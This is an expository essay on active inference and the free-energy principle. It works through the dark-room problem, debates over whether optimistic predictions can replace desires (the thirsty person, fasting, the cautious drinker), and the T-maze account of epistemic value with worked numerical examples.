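Friston and colleagues anticipate this complaint in their 2009 paper. They grant that they might seem to have done all the hard work, and that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". They conclude that it may be a mistake to say that agents optimize their behaviour at all, since an agent only has to improve its model of the world. This seems right about their car. But if they supplied the desire, the simulation shows how an agent can achieve a goal by expecting to achieve it, and leaves open how an agent comes to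 have a goal.

The training supplied both a destination and a route, but later agents have succeeded without being given the route. *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* describes a car that plans 20 steps ahead and works out that it must first move away from the goal. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared agents given a definite goal for every step with agents given only the final goal. Both kinds had to get from one corner of a three-by-three grid to the opposite one. The ten agents with a goal for every step all succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Those with only the final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six shortest routes, so they might cope better if one were blocked.

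In both cases the designer still had to specify the destination because, as Torresan and colleagues note, active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) says that a user can write an agent's goals explicitly into its world model and counts this in the theory's favour, but animals have no user to set their goals.

The source of the goal matters because the 2009 method would have worked just as well with a worse one. If the researchers had left the landscape alone during the 16 trials, the agent would have learned that cars roll to the valley floor and stay there. In the test it would have found exactly what it expected, leaving no error for the engine to remove, so the same learning rule and engine would have produced a dark-room agent.

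### Why an inaccurate model can be useful

That hypothetical agent would have had the more accurate model. The agent that reached the parking place believed in a force that no longer existed, and this false belief moved the car. Friston and colleagues make this point when they write that action tries to conceal the discrepancy between the model and the real equations.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, used an agent-based simulation to investigate the paradox. As in their other paper of that year, they attribute it to the demand for accurate models, which they associate with traditional computational theories of the mind. If the purpose of a model is to predict correctly, an agent would do well to stay in a room where nothing happens, because such a room is easy to predict.

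They had already shown how an agent can do without accuracy. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, simulated a vehicle with a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side. One might expect such a vehicle to need a model of where it is and where the lamp is. Its model contains neither, and consists mostly of two rules:

expected speed of the right wheel = brightness on the left + noise

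expected speed of the left wheel = brightness on the right + noise

The rules are false as a description of the world, since light does not turn wheels. But Baltieri and Buckley gave the light readings a high precision, the rules a lower one and the sensed wheel speeds the lowest. The vehicle therefore estimates the brightness correctly, expects the wheel speeds set by the rules, and turns its wheels at those speeds. If the lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings left towards the lamp. Baltieri and Buckley ran ten vehicles from random starting positions for five simulated seconds. The vehicles drove towards the light and sped up as they got close.

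The free energy of the vehicle Baltieri and Buckley tracked reached its minimum after about 0.05 seconds, but the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the lamp, so arriving there did not reduce its free energy. The vehicle only had to keep its wheel speeds adjusted to the brightness, and its movement to the lamp was a by-product. Baltieri and Buckley admit that one could deny this is a generative model in the strict sense, but they would judge a model by what it enables an agent to do.

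By changing the rules, they also reproduced three other vehicles from a well-known set of thought experiments by Valentino Braitenberg.

| Vehicle | Sensor that sets each wheel's expected speed | Effect of brighter light | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressor | Opposite side | Faster | Drives at the lamp and speeds up |
| Coward | Same side | Faster | Flees the lamp, then slows down |
| Lover | Same side | Slower | Approaches the lamp and slows down |
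| Explorer | Opposite side | Slower | Moves away from the lamp and speeds up |

All four agents minimize their free energy as soon as their wheels follow the rules. The coward is close to a dark-room agent, since it runs from the light and slows down where the light is dim, and it minimizes free energy as well as the aggressor does. Dropping the demand for accuracy therefore removes one reason to expect agents to seek the dark, but doesn't give them a reason to seek anything else. What they seek depends on the rules Baltieri and Buckley chose.

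The vehicle can also fail to act, like the car that doesn't resist gravity. When Baltieri and Buckley raised the precision of the sensed wheel speeds and lowered the precision of the rules, the vehicle still detected the light, but it correctly estimated that its wheels were stationary and did not move.

### Value as evidence

In animals, evolution and development are supposed to instil the kind of expectations that the experimenters trained into the car. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) make this claim in *What is value* as part of a larger argument that theories of behaviour should replace reward with evidence.

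They argue that explaining behaviour by reward is circular, because it defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximizes value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. This doesn't explain where values come from. They add that it would be hard to write down a reward function that explains why anyone is reading their paper.

They propose that value is the logarithm of the evidence for an agent's model, where "evidence" means the probability the model gives to what the agent observes. Suppose that one model of a fish's life gives a probability of 0.99 to being in water each hour, and another gives 0.5. After ten hours in water, the first model gives the whole record a probability of 0.90 and the second about 0.001, so the evidence favours the first by more than 900 to one. The log evidence for a model is its surprisal with the sign reversed. By staying in the water, a fish keeps its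 surprisal low and gathers evidence for a model of itself as a creature that lives in water.

Friston and colleagues bring in goals by showing that a theorist can rewrite any optimal policy as a set of prior beliefs. A desire to reduce a cost becomes a belief that the agent's states will change in the way that reduces it, and the agent acts to make that belief true. On its own, this would only replace the question of where the costs come from with that of where the beliefs come from.

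Friston and colleagues answer that beliefs at each level are optimized at a slower level above. Brain activity infers the causes of present sensations. Learning adjusts the connections that this inference relies on, and development removes some of those connections, which changes the form of the model. Over many generations, natural selection may choose among whole models as a statistician chooses among hypotheses. Friston and colleagues hold that all these processes maximize the same quantity, the time-averaged evidence for a model.

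The charge of circularity applies only to careless uses of reward. It doesn't apply to a programmer who writes down a reward function before the agent acts, or to a psychologist who measures how hard a rat will work for sugar and uses the result to predict its other choices. The free-energy principle is also circular, in that it contains a tautology that Friston called deliberate. The 2012 argument is stronger in its claim that a theory of behaviour should explain where values come from, and it offers an explanation that readers can examine.

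### What development and selection can supply

The mountain car's training resembles a sheltered childhood. Carers feed an infant long before it can feed itself, so it might come to expect food much as the car came to expect the parking place. In 2009 Friston and colleagues concluded that the way to change an agent's behaviour is to expose it to a new environment. But exposure alone can't create goals, because children who often go hungry do not grow up to seek hunger. Carers, like the experimenters, also have goals of their own that need explaining. At least some expectations must therefore come from before birth, and natural selection is the remaining explanation for them.

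The comparison between selection and statistics has a mathematical basis. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each model by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the results to add up to one. A simple model of selection multiplies each type's share of the population by its average number of surviving offspring, then rescales in the same way. The two calculations agree if each type's average number of surviving offspring is proportional to the probability of the data under the corresponding model, but nothing guarantees that it is.

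Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two types of bird. In each generation, the type that stays at home has one nat less surprisal than the type that wanders, but the wanderers leave twice as many surviving young. After ten generations, the evidence favours the stay-at-homes by about 22,000 to one, while the wanderers outnumber them by 1,024 to one. Selection would maximize evidence by definition if a defender insisted that the wanderers must have the better model, properly described, because there are more of them. A biologist would still have to count the young to find out which type had more evidence.

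Klein makes a related point when he distinguishes existing from being well adapted. The argument from survival infers the second from the first, but an animal can do well at one and badly at the other. A mule may keep its body within the required limits for decades, yet it almost never leaves offspring. A Pacific salmon is very well adapted even though it dies after spawning. If selection favours whatever leaves descendants, it will favour predictable lives only where they help animals do that. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Ha and Metz, 2019) describes the world models found in nature as by-products of competing pressures for survival. On this account, animals predict because it helped their ancestors survive, which is nearly the reverse of saying that they survive in order to keep their predictions true.

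Over enough generations, selection can do more than eliminate fatal goals. It can also favour an inherited tendency whose carriers leave only slightly more offspring than others, which is presumably how human bodies came to hold their temperature so close to 37 degrees. But selection acts on inherited differences across a population, and in past surroundings. One sister may want to be a cellist and the other a pilot, and selection need not have determined either ambition. It also cannot have given anyone an expectation of reading papers about free energy. Friston and colleagues explain why someone reads their paper by a much more general belief, that looking at the text will reduce uncertainty about what comes next.

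The evolutionary answer is therefore most convincing for needs that every member of a species shares, such as having enough water in the body. The expectation that such a need will be met has to persist even when long experience contradicts it. The mountain car simulation did not test this, because the researchers had switched off the car's learning.

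## The thirsty person: whether optimistic predictions can replace desires

Friston and colleagues could switch off their simulated car's learning, but people learn all the time. Suppose someone has been sitting in a dark room since morning and is getting thirsty. Anyone, whatever their theory of the mind, would expect this person to get up and look for water. Between 2018 and 2020, philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists argued about whether a theory that explains behaviour by prediction alone justifies that expectation.

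Friston said in 2009 that dehydration would be surprising, and other defenders agree. The blog post *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* says that people do not expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely in the long run, so prediction error must grow for anyone who stays in the room. Colin Klein, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objected in *What do predictive coders want?* that hunger in a dark room is very easy to predict. In a passage that Sun and Firestone (2020) quote in *The Dark Room Problem*, Klein imagines lying with closed eyes and forecasting the signals from an empty stomach: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". People do leave rooms to eat and drink, but Klein wants to know why minimizing prediction error would make them do so.

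Klein is right that severe thirst is unsurprising to someone who has forecast it. If a person judges at noon that they have a 95 percent chance of being severely thirsty by six, then severe thirst at six has a surprisal of only 0.05 nats. A defender of surprise minimization will answer that surprisal should be measured under a model of a healthy human life, which might give severe thirst a probability of one percent and so a surprisal of 4.61 nats. Both calculations are correct for the probabilities they use. The person evidently has the forecast, since they can tell us about it. The defender has to show that the person also expects not to be severely thirsty, and that the forecast does not correct this expectation.

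### Predictions that resist evidence

Clark had considered this difficulty in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), admitting that the claim that people predict food and water "seems plainly false", since someone living through a famine learns to expect hunger. Clark suggests that perhaps only the conscious person expects hunger, while parts of the brain closely linked to action may go on predicting food and water. This would explain why starving people keep looking for food they do not expect to find.

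Clark then doubts whether something so deep is a prediction at all. It may be more like the skin's ability to heal, a structural feature of the body that fits an animal to its surroundings. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark treats it as part of the background against which genuine prediction takes place. This view of thirst is plausible, but accepting it means conceding Klein's main point, because the person would then get up for a reason other than a prediction.

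Defenders who keep the word "prediction" usually say that the prediction resists evidence because it has high precision. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe this mechanism for the prediction "I do not have low blood sugar", and it would work the same way for thirst. The person predicts, with very high precision, that their body has enough water. Signals from the body conflict with this prediction but have too little weight to change it. So the person acts, as the simulated car did, and fetches a drink. Once they have drunk enough, the signals match the prediction, which has stayed the same throughout.

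But a thirsty person usually notices being thirsty. A prediction of no thirst with a hundred times the precision of the body's signals would almost cancel them, as happened with the car's estimate of its speed. If the signals indicated a thirst of six on a scale from zero to ten, the brain's best estimate would be 0.06, and the person would presumably feel fine.

Klein mentions a related point, due to Schwarz, in a note to *What do predictive coders want?*. On most versions of the theory, people perceive the content of their brain's best current hypothesis. Someone who acts by predicting a goal would then have to hallucinate having reached it. The thirsty person would reach for a glass of water because they saw one already in their hand. Klein calls this absurd, and notes that it would not arise if organisms predicted actions instead of goal states, because they could then perceive both the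 problem and their progress towards solving it.

Yon and colleagues raise a similar objection, using the example of someone reaching for a mug. They argue that precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could change it. So a prediction cannot be both a desire and a belief that responds to evidence at the same time. Theorists therefore have to suppose that the brain gives less weight to what it senses of a movement until the movement is complete. But when something disturbs a reach halfway, people see the disturbance and correct for it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish between what is likely and what the person wants, but they deny that this could be true of every level.

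A theorist could assign the high precision to the error instead. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) takes up a similar suggestion from Allen and Tsakiris. Because a healthy person's core temperature hardly varies, the brain can predict it very reliably, and any departure automatically receives high precision. The same reasoning would help explain why thirst is so hard to ignore. But elsewhere in the theory, a precise error leads the brain to revise its prediction, so the theorist still has to explain why this error leads the person to drink.

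### Unsafe water and a day of fasting

The stubborn prediction also needs specific content. Sun and Firestone consider "I won't die of thirst", but find it too vague to guide anyone's behaviour. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is better. If no evidence could change this prediction, a thirsty person who was not drinking could remove the prediction error only by drinking.

Yet people do seem to change the prediction that they will drink. Klein's examples, as Sun and Firestone present them, are thirsty people who could drink but don't, because they have learned that the water around them is unsafe, are keeping a religious fast, or are on hunger strike. If they manage this by revising the prediction, then anyone who is thirsty could remove the error by ceasing to predict a drink, which is easier than finding one.

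A longer record of experience does not remove the difficulty. The agent locked in the dark room had only ten earlier hours of experience, and soon came to expect the dark. Suppose a person has been thirsty a thousand times and had a drink on 999 of them, then gets lost in a desert and has no water the next twenty times. The probability of drinking when thirsty falls only from 0.999 to 0.98, so this person keeps looking for water. But it would take nearly a thousand thirsty occasions without a drink to bring the probability down to a half, whereas a single warning on a well is enough to stop most people from drinking from it.

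A theorist can add exceptions, so that the prediction is that the person drinks when thirsty unless the water is unsafe or they are fasting. Sun and Firestone reply that nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, so it is unclear how that exception could enter a prediction that experience cannot change. They add that with enough exceptions, the prediction merely describes how people act instead of causing them to act.

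Klein developed the argument in the chapter *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). A Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without a separate desire. Klein starts from David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences", meaning that what people want does not follow from what they think likely. As Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum summarize the argument in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Klein holds that people with separate desires can adapt more easily. When they learn that the tap water is contaminated, they come to prefer bottled drinks without changing their other beliefs.

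The contaminated water is not the best example for Klein's purpose. Someone who hears that a well is unsafe still ultimately wants to be healthy and to stop being thirsty, and has only learned a fact about the well. A predictive theorist can copy this explanation by giving the person a prediction of being healthy and hydrated that resists revision, along with a revisable prediction about what the well's water would do to them.

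Fasting is harder to explain this way, because the person has learned nothing new about water. They could drink safely, they know they will be thirsty until sunset, and they put up with it because something else matters more to them. Defenders of a theory that leaves out desires have to explain how one stubborn prediction can override another, and why it stops doing so at sunset.

### Precision that changes with the occasion

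Clark replied to Klein and other critics in *Beyond desire?* (2020), which calls the worry about motivation "fundamentally misplaced". On Clark's account, people's prior beliefs shape their predictions, and a single kind of state functions as both belief and desire. Wanting a drink, on this view, is predicting the experiences one would have while drinking.

Everyone has many such predictions at once, so Clark needs to explain why a person acts on one rather than another. He again appeals to precision, which now varies with the occasion. In a passage that Kiverstein and colleagues quote, Clark writes that as hunger, thirst and outer circumstances "ebb and flow", some predictions gain precision and can drive action immediately, while others stay in the background. During the day, the prediction of keeping the fast would have more precision than the prediction of drinking, and after sunset it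 would have less.

This avoids the dilemma as Klein stated it, because no prediction has to be permanently immune to evidence. But precision now has to explain everything that the strength of a desire used to explain. Precision was originally a measure of reliability, like the precision of a thermometer, and someone who is fasting has not discovered that drinking is a less reliable way to quench thirst. Clark argues that the theory is no worse off here than its rivals, which also have to explain why some possibilities motivate us and others do not. This is partly fair, since calling piety and thirst desires does not tell us which will be stronger. But the rival theories do not have to claim that the strength of a motive is an estimate of reliability.

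Kiverstein and colleagues, who want the predictive theory to succeed, ask why a very precise prediction should move anyone to act. It seems possible to be sure of something and indifferent to it. They answer that people feel departures from certain privileged predictions as good or bad. These predictions concern both bodily needs and the habits and skills that make up a person's way of life, such as drinking coffee in the morning. This answer fits thirst well, since thirst is unpleasant. But if someone drinks partly because thirst feels bad, a philosopher who believes in desires would find little to object to in that explanation.

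### Skinner, Chomsky and self-prediction

Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, published their article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in May 2020. They concede to Friston that if people predict that they do not linger in dark rooms, the theory does imply that they should leave. But they worry about what sort of explanation this is, and they compare it with a famous episode in the history of psychology.

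B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, tried to account for all human behaviour by reinforcement, in which rewards make an action more frequent. Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that people do many things nobody rewards them for, such as talking to themselves, making music in private, and imitating the sounds of cars and aeroplanes. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves, because they find these activities rewarding. Chomsky replied that this is either false or true of anything anyone could do, and that in the second case "reinforcement" explains nothing.

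Sun and Firestone think that the same dilemma applies to self-prediction. Either people do not predict how long they will stay in rooms, or they do, and a theorist can invent a similar prediction to fit any behaviour. The theorist could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, or give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. One of their examples comes from a 2018 paper that Friston co-wrote, which explains why people seek company by a prior belief that "brains don't like to be alone".

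This is the triviality problem that Sims described, and it arises whether our thirsty person drinks or fasts. The charge is fair when theorists choose the prediction after seeing the behaviour, but it would fail if researchers could change a person's prediction independently and then see their behaviour change.

### Controlled optimism

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark came close to offering such a test in *Controlled Optimism* (2020). They call a prediction optimistic if it is biased towards a favourable state that the person then brings about by acting. For example, a person keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine. Their best evidence is the placebo effect. People who confidently expect pain relief feel less pain, and the effect reaches as far down as the spinal cord. When experimenters change how confident people are, the size of the effect changes too. People who expect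 too much are soon disappointed and trust later expectations less, which is why they call the optimism controlled.

In placebo studies, researchers change the prediction first and measure the result afterwards, so the explanation is not trivial. But these studies show that a prediction can change what someone feels, while the theory needs predictions that make people go and get something. A thirsty person who responded like the placebo patients would feel less thirsty because they expected water, and so would have less reason to leave the room.

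Van de Cruys and colleagues also borrow William James's argument that the evidence for a belief sometimes becomes available only to people who already hold it. For example, a thirsty traveller who assumes there is a spring over the next hill will be the one to find it. The researchers add that depression seems to go with both greater realism and less motivation. This fits their theory, though depression might cause the two separately.

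Van de Cruys and colleagues answer Klein's dilemma by saying that people learn when to act on a prediction and when to revise it. Expectations about this are part of the generative model. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or because a person adopts the goals of parents and friends. Their ranking is not fixed. In a hunger striker, they write, social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than those concerning the body. They would most naturally say the same about a fast, and this explains how an exception for fasting could arise without being innate.

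They suggest that whether a prediction works as a goal or a belief depends largely on how confident the person is of making it come true. In their example, a child who thinks of herself as a "math whiz" discovers that she is not that good at maths. She lowers her expectations, and what had been a goal becomes more like a belief. By the same rule, a thirsty person who knows there is a tap in the corridor will act, while one who is sure there is no water for a hundred miles may give up.

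This improves considerably on the idea of an unrevisable prediction, because it makes the theory more flexible and gives a condition for acting that one could check. But it cannot be the whole condition, since people are confident that they could do many things they don't intend to do, such as pouring the water on the floor instead of drinking it.

### Is belief-desire psychology circular too?

Van de Cruys and colleagues also argue that the charge of triviality applies to their critics. The traditional explanation of why people do charitable things is that they want to act charitably, which is hardly more informative than saying that they predict they will. Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that traditional theories are harder to test than their own because those theories posit an "elusive and degenerate duality" of beliefs and desires. In their view, a predictive theorist need only specify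 an organism's body and niche, and with them its initial expectations, and everything else must follow from the attempt to minimize long-term prediction error.

They are right that "because they wanted to" is often an empty answer. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, their rejoinder of the same year, acknowledge that not everyone shares their feeling about which theory is trivial. But a desire explains more when we combine it with different beliefs. A thirsty person who wants water will turn left if told the tap is on the left, turn right if told it is on the right, and stay put if told the supply is shut off. A researcher can also strengthen the desire without changing these beliefs, for example by giving the person salty crisps. The traditional explanation is circular only if the only evidence for the desire is the action it explains.

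A predictive theorist could carry out the same tests by varying precision. So the countercharge puts the two theories on a more equal footing, but does not show that prediction explains more. Proving the claim that everything follows from an organism's body and niche would show that. But to predict whether a particular person will keep a fast, researchers would have to measure the precision that upbringing and habit have given to that person's expectations, and Van de Cruys and colleagues do not say how.

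Some defenders reject the demand for a test. Sun and Firestone quote an interview in which Friston and the interviewers discuss whether it is a "category error" to call a framework falsifiable. Sun and Firestone find this "a little too clever", because reinforcement was also a framework, and one could still show that it did not cover everything people do. Skinner preferred reinforcement because he thought talk of inner mental states was unscientific, and they ask what comparable reason there is for redescribing the mind in terms of prediction. Yon and colleagues offer one, which is that the same principles apply to a brain, a bacterium or a birch tree, but they think this generality leaves the framework explaining less about animals that do have desires.

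*Predictive Processing* (2020), a contribution to the exchange that Klein archived unpublished because it had become too compact for a letter, raises a different problem, speed. In the standard version of the theory, lower levels of the brain report only errors to the levels above. If the report is brief, the brain needs many rounds of guessing to reach the right answer. Klein compares this to feeding a fussy toddler who only ever says no. If the child will accept just one of eight foods, a parent who offers them one at a time needs four and a half attempts on average. If the child could name the food, the parent would need only one. If the error report is instead detailed enough to identify the answer, the brain might as well send the answer. Speed matters more when a lion is approaching than when someone is getting thirsty. Klein allows that reporting only errors is sometimes worthwhile,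 as in the control of movement, but insists that a theory can describe behaviour with great mathematical precision and still be wrong about the mechanism.

### The Homeostatic Room and the ascetic

In the rejoinder, Sun and Firestone take the dark room with a drip feed, add a thermostat and whatever else the body requires, and call it the Homeostatic Room. Someone who expected only to have a healthy body would have no prediction error to remove there, but most people would still want to leave.

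This is a good argument against Hohwy, whom Sun and Firestone quote as saying that our expected states depend on what it takes to maintain homeostasis, the stable internal conditions that keep a body alive. It is weaker against Van de Cruys and colleagues, who had already included expectations that people acquire from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone admit that an occupant who was also optimistic about seeing friends and going on hikes might leave. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, had offered a separate reply, that people leave dark rooms to gain information.

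Sun and Firestone object that we can't tell which predictions are optimistic until we know what the person desires, and the theory was supposed to do without desires. To be optimistic is roughly to predict that what you want to happen will happen. For most people, predicting a feast with friends is optimistic, but an ascetic might be optimistic in predicting a day of solitary meditation. They add that defining optimism by what was good for our ancestors would not help, because the ascetic shows that people do not always follow their evolutionary drives.

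A defender can answer this by dropping the word "optimistic". On the definition by precision, the important predictions are those that resist evidence and lead to action, whether or not they are pleasant. The ascetic has acquired a precise expectation of solitude, perhaps from a religious community, and acts on it. Sun and Firestone's objection then no longer applies to the mechanism, but the defender has to stop saying that people leave dark rooms because they are optimistic. On this account, people leave because the predictions that resist evidence happen to be mostly about food, company and daylight, and the defender still has to explain why.

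### The drinker who takes precautions

The strongest argument in the rejoinder concerns predictions that people hope will turn out false. Suppose the thirsty person recovers and goes out with friends that evening. They know their habits and predict that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. Sun and Firestone point out that the traditional explanation is simple. The person believes they will drink too much and desires not to.

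On the predictive theory, a person who predicts that they will drink too much should do so, because drinking less would create a prediction error. Friends who have heard the prediction should encourage the drinking to minimize their own error. In reality, such a warning usually leads friends to discourage it. Sun and Firestone add that people who anticipate a stock-market crash do not try to cause one, and that people who think their candidate will lose do not canvass for the opponent.

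An example shows what goes wrong when a forecast also serves as a goal. Suppose the person has an 80 percent chance of drinking too much if they carry a full wallet and a 30 percent chance if they carry little cash. If the 80 percent forecast is also their goal, they should judge both options by how closely the evening is likely to match it. If they instead have a separate preference distribution that gives drinking too much a probability of only 10 percent, they will judge the options by that.

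| What the person takes | Chance of drinking too much | Expected surprisal if the forecast is the goal | Expected surprisal under separate preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full wallet | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| Little cash | 0.3 | 1.19 | 0.76 |

The person whose forecast is also their goal takes the full wallet, while the one whose preferences are separate from their forecast leaves most of the cash at home, as a sensible drinker would.

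Sun and Firestone anticipate two replies. The first is that people may not know their own predictions, and the drinker unknowingly predicts a sober evening. That would mean people can be badly wrong about a prediction they have just made out loud. The second is that the prediction may have two parts, and the drinker expects either to drink too much or to take successful precautions. A theorist who gives this reply has to explain what limits the list of alternatives and what selects one of them. Sun and Firestone also doubt that these replies would cover the stock market or the election.

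Those two examples seem easier for the defenders to explain. If a prediction becomes a goal only when people are confident of bringing it about, an investor will not try to cause a crash, since no ordinary investor could. Drinking too much is a harder case because almost anyone can do it. The drinker is confident that they will drink too much and that they are able to, yet still tries not to.

Van de Cruys and colleagues also argue that predictions engage the body chiefly when they concern the sensations of movement, such as the feel of an arm lifting a glass. "I will drink too much tonight" is a more abstract prediction and need not move any muscles. This would explain why the drinker does not immediately start drinking, but it does not explain the precautions, which are also movements. On this theory, someone who leaves cash at home must have a precise prediction of doing so, and that prediction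 must come from a prediction of a sober evening or from something else that favours one.

Yon and colleagues describe the opposite kind of case. People with drug addictions can expect a substance to give them no pleasure and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases are less damaging to the theory than the drinker's, because a predictive theorist can say that someone with an addiction has two predictions with different contents, one about what they will do and another about how it will feel. The drinker's belief and desire are both about whether they will drink too much.

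### Later answers to the pessimism problem

Work since 2020 bears on the drinker mostly indirectly. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, distinguish models of how the brain controls movement from models of how people make decisions. They argue that the decision models can represent desires as preferred observations. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, they illustrate this with three agents who want ice cream strongly, weakly or not at all, and whose prior preferences produce larger or smaller prediction errors when they have no ice cream. Such an agent can predict that it will drink too much and prefer not to. Junker and colleagues describe one that learns its surroundings are entirely blue but still prefers red, and argue that it has desires under another name.

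In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) agree that "optimism" is a poor name for the predictions that lead to action, because people can also wish for bad outcomes. Someone can wish for "doom and gloom" and act to bring it about. This describes self-sabotage, which Sun and Firestone had set aside as a special case. It does not explain how someone can predict a bad outcome and prevent it.

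Fisher and Hohwy also offer a new explanation of why people leave the dark room. Everything tends towards disorder, so an agent should lose confidence over time that its surroundings will stay as they are. The room seems increasingly uncertain, and the agent leaves in the hope that somewhere else will be safer for a while. They reserve the word "optimism" for this hope and for the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes, which researchers have found in people and in animals as different as goats and bees. Their explanation may show why someone would eventually leave even the Homeostatic Room. But it applies equally to a room with a tap in it, and it doesn't explain why a thirsty person would look for water once they were in the corridor.

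By 2026 some supporters of active inference no longer wanted to explain behaviour without desires. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about agency in AI systems, holds that the theory "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of belief and desire, and traces unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect assumptions in the model. This view easily explains the drinker, who believes that they will drink too much and would prefer not to. Sun and Firestone had described this as the traditional explanation in 2020.

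## The T-maze: leaving the room to gain information

A preference for staying sober may explain why the drinker leaves cash at home. It is harder to see which preference makes people feel for the light switch in a dark room where they expect to find nothing they want. Friston and his supporters' second reply to the dark-room objection addresses such cases. They argue that agents act to find things out as well as to get what they prefer. Friston and five co-authors introduced the standard demonstration, a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze, in 2015.

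### A cue and two arms

The animal starts at the junction of the T. Food is in either the left or the right arm, and the animal doesn't know which. The bottom arm has no food, but a cue there shows where the food is. The animal has only two moves and, as *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* explains, it must stay in the left or right arm once it has entered. It therefore does best to go to the cue first and then to the arm the cue indicates.

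The animal's generative model has eight hidden states, one for each combination of the animal's four possible locations and the food's two. Food is attractive and an empty arm is aversive. *Generalised free energy and active inference*, which reuses the maze, describes the starting point and the cue as neutral. At the starting point, the model gives each of the cue's two signals a probability of a half wherever the food is, so nothing the animal sees there can tell it where the food is. Friston and his co-authors remark in a note that the animal is "in the dark".

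*Making the Environment an Informative Place* reports a simulation of this kind. The agent first visited the cue, then went to the correct arm, and collected the food on most trials. An agent that did not represent its own uncertainty would go straight to an arm and miss the food half the time, at least until it had learned by trial and error. After enough repetitions of the maze, the first agent stopped visiting the cue.

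Rats in real T-mazes do something similar. On the first few trials they pause at the junction and seem to consider each arm in turn, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. Later they run by habit, but the pauses return if an experimenter moves the food. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* reproduces this pattern with an agent that deliberates only while deliberation can still reduce its uncertainty. The match is encouraging, though a theory in which habits gradually replace planning would also predict that the pauses fade.

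### Two ways of writing expected free energy

An active inference agent chooses between policies by predicting what it would observe under each and calculating the expected free energy, G. It favours the policy with the lowest score. For a policy π,

G(π) = −E[ln p*(o)] − E[KL[q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π)]],

where E stands for an average over the observations the agent predicts. The first term is the expected surprisal under the agent's preferences, as in the example of the three lives. The second term subtracts the epistemic value, which is how far the agent expects the observation to move its beliefs about hidden states.

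The animal begins by giving each arm a probability of 0.5 of holding the food. In a silent, dark corner it would observe the same thing wherever the food was, so its belief would not change and the epistemic value is 0 nats. At the cue it would become certain which arm held the food. The divergence of that certainty from its initial belief is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. This is the same for both signals, so the epistemic value of visiting the cue is 0.69 nats. On a second visit the animal would already know where the food was, so the epistemic value would be ln(1/1), or 0.

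Suppose a lamp in the dark corner flashes red or green at random. The next flash is as hard to predict as the cue's signal, since both have an entropy of 0.69 nats. But the color doesn't depend on where the food is, so by Bayes' rule the animal still believes that left and right are equally likely. The information gain is again 0, so an agent that seeks information in this sense is not simply seeking surprise.

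The lamp also suggests another way to calculate the gain. It equals the entropy of the observation as the agent now sees things, minus the average entropy the observation would have for someone who knew the hidden state. For the cue this is 0.69 − 0, and for the lamp it is 0.69 − 0.69. The first term of G, as before, equals the KL divergence from the preferences plus the entropy of the observations. When we combine the two expressions, the entropy of the observations cancels:

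G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p*(o)] + E[H[p(o|s)]].

The literature calls the first of these terms risk and the second ambiguity. Ambiguity is the randomness that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the hidden state. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) still uses both forms of the equation.

The second form also matters for the agent that wanted to eat forever, because it doesn't include the entropy term that favoured doing the same thing all the time. When observations reveal the hidden state exactly, ambiguity is zero and G equals the KL divergence, which favoured a mixture of meals, walks and darkness.

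Suppose that the arm with the food yields it nine times in ten, and the other arm yields food one time in ten. Suppose also that the preference distribution gives food a probability of 0.64, each of the cue's two signals 0.16, and an empty arm 0.04. The scores for the first move, rounded and in nats, are then as follows.

| Place | Expected surprisal | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
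| Starting point, with random signals | 1.83 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| Left or right arm | 1.83 | 0.37 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Cue | 1.83 | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |

The three places satisfy the animal's preferences equally well, so it visits the cue because it will learn most there. If the signal points left, the animal goes left because that arm has the lowest score, 0.72, compared with 1.83 for staying at the cue and 2.94 for the right arm.

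### When there is nothing left to learn

Now suppose the animal does not care about food and gives all four observations a probability of 0.25. Every place has an expected surprisal of 1.39 nats, so only information can make their scores differ. The starting point scores 1.39, the arms 1.02 and the cue 0.69. The animal leaves the dark without wanting anything it might find outside. But once it has seen the cue, every place scores 1.39, so it has no reason to keep moving or to avoid a dark corner.

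This answers part of what Sims called the positive problem, because the animal explores without having to expect that it will explore. But its curiosity runs out unless there is more to learn than where the food is today.

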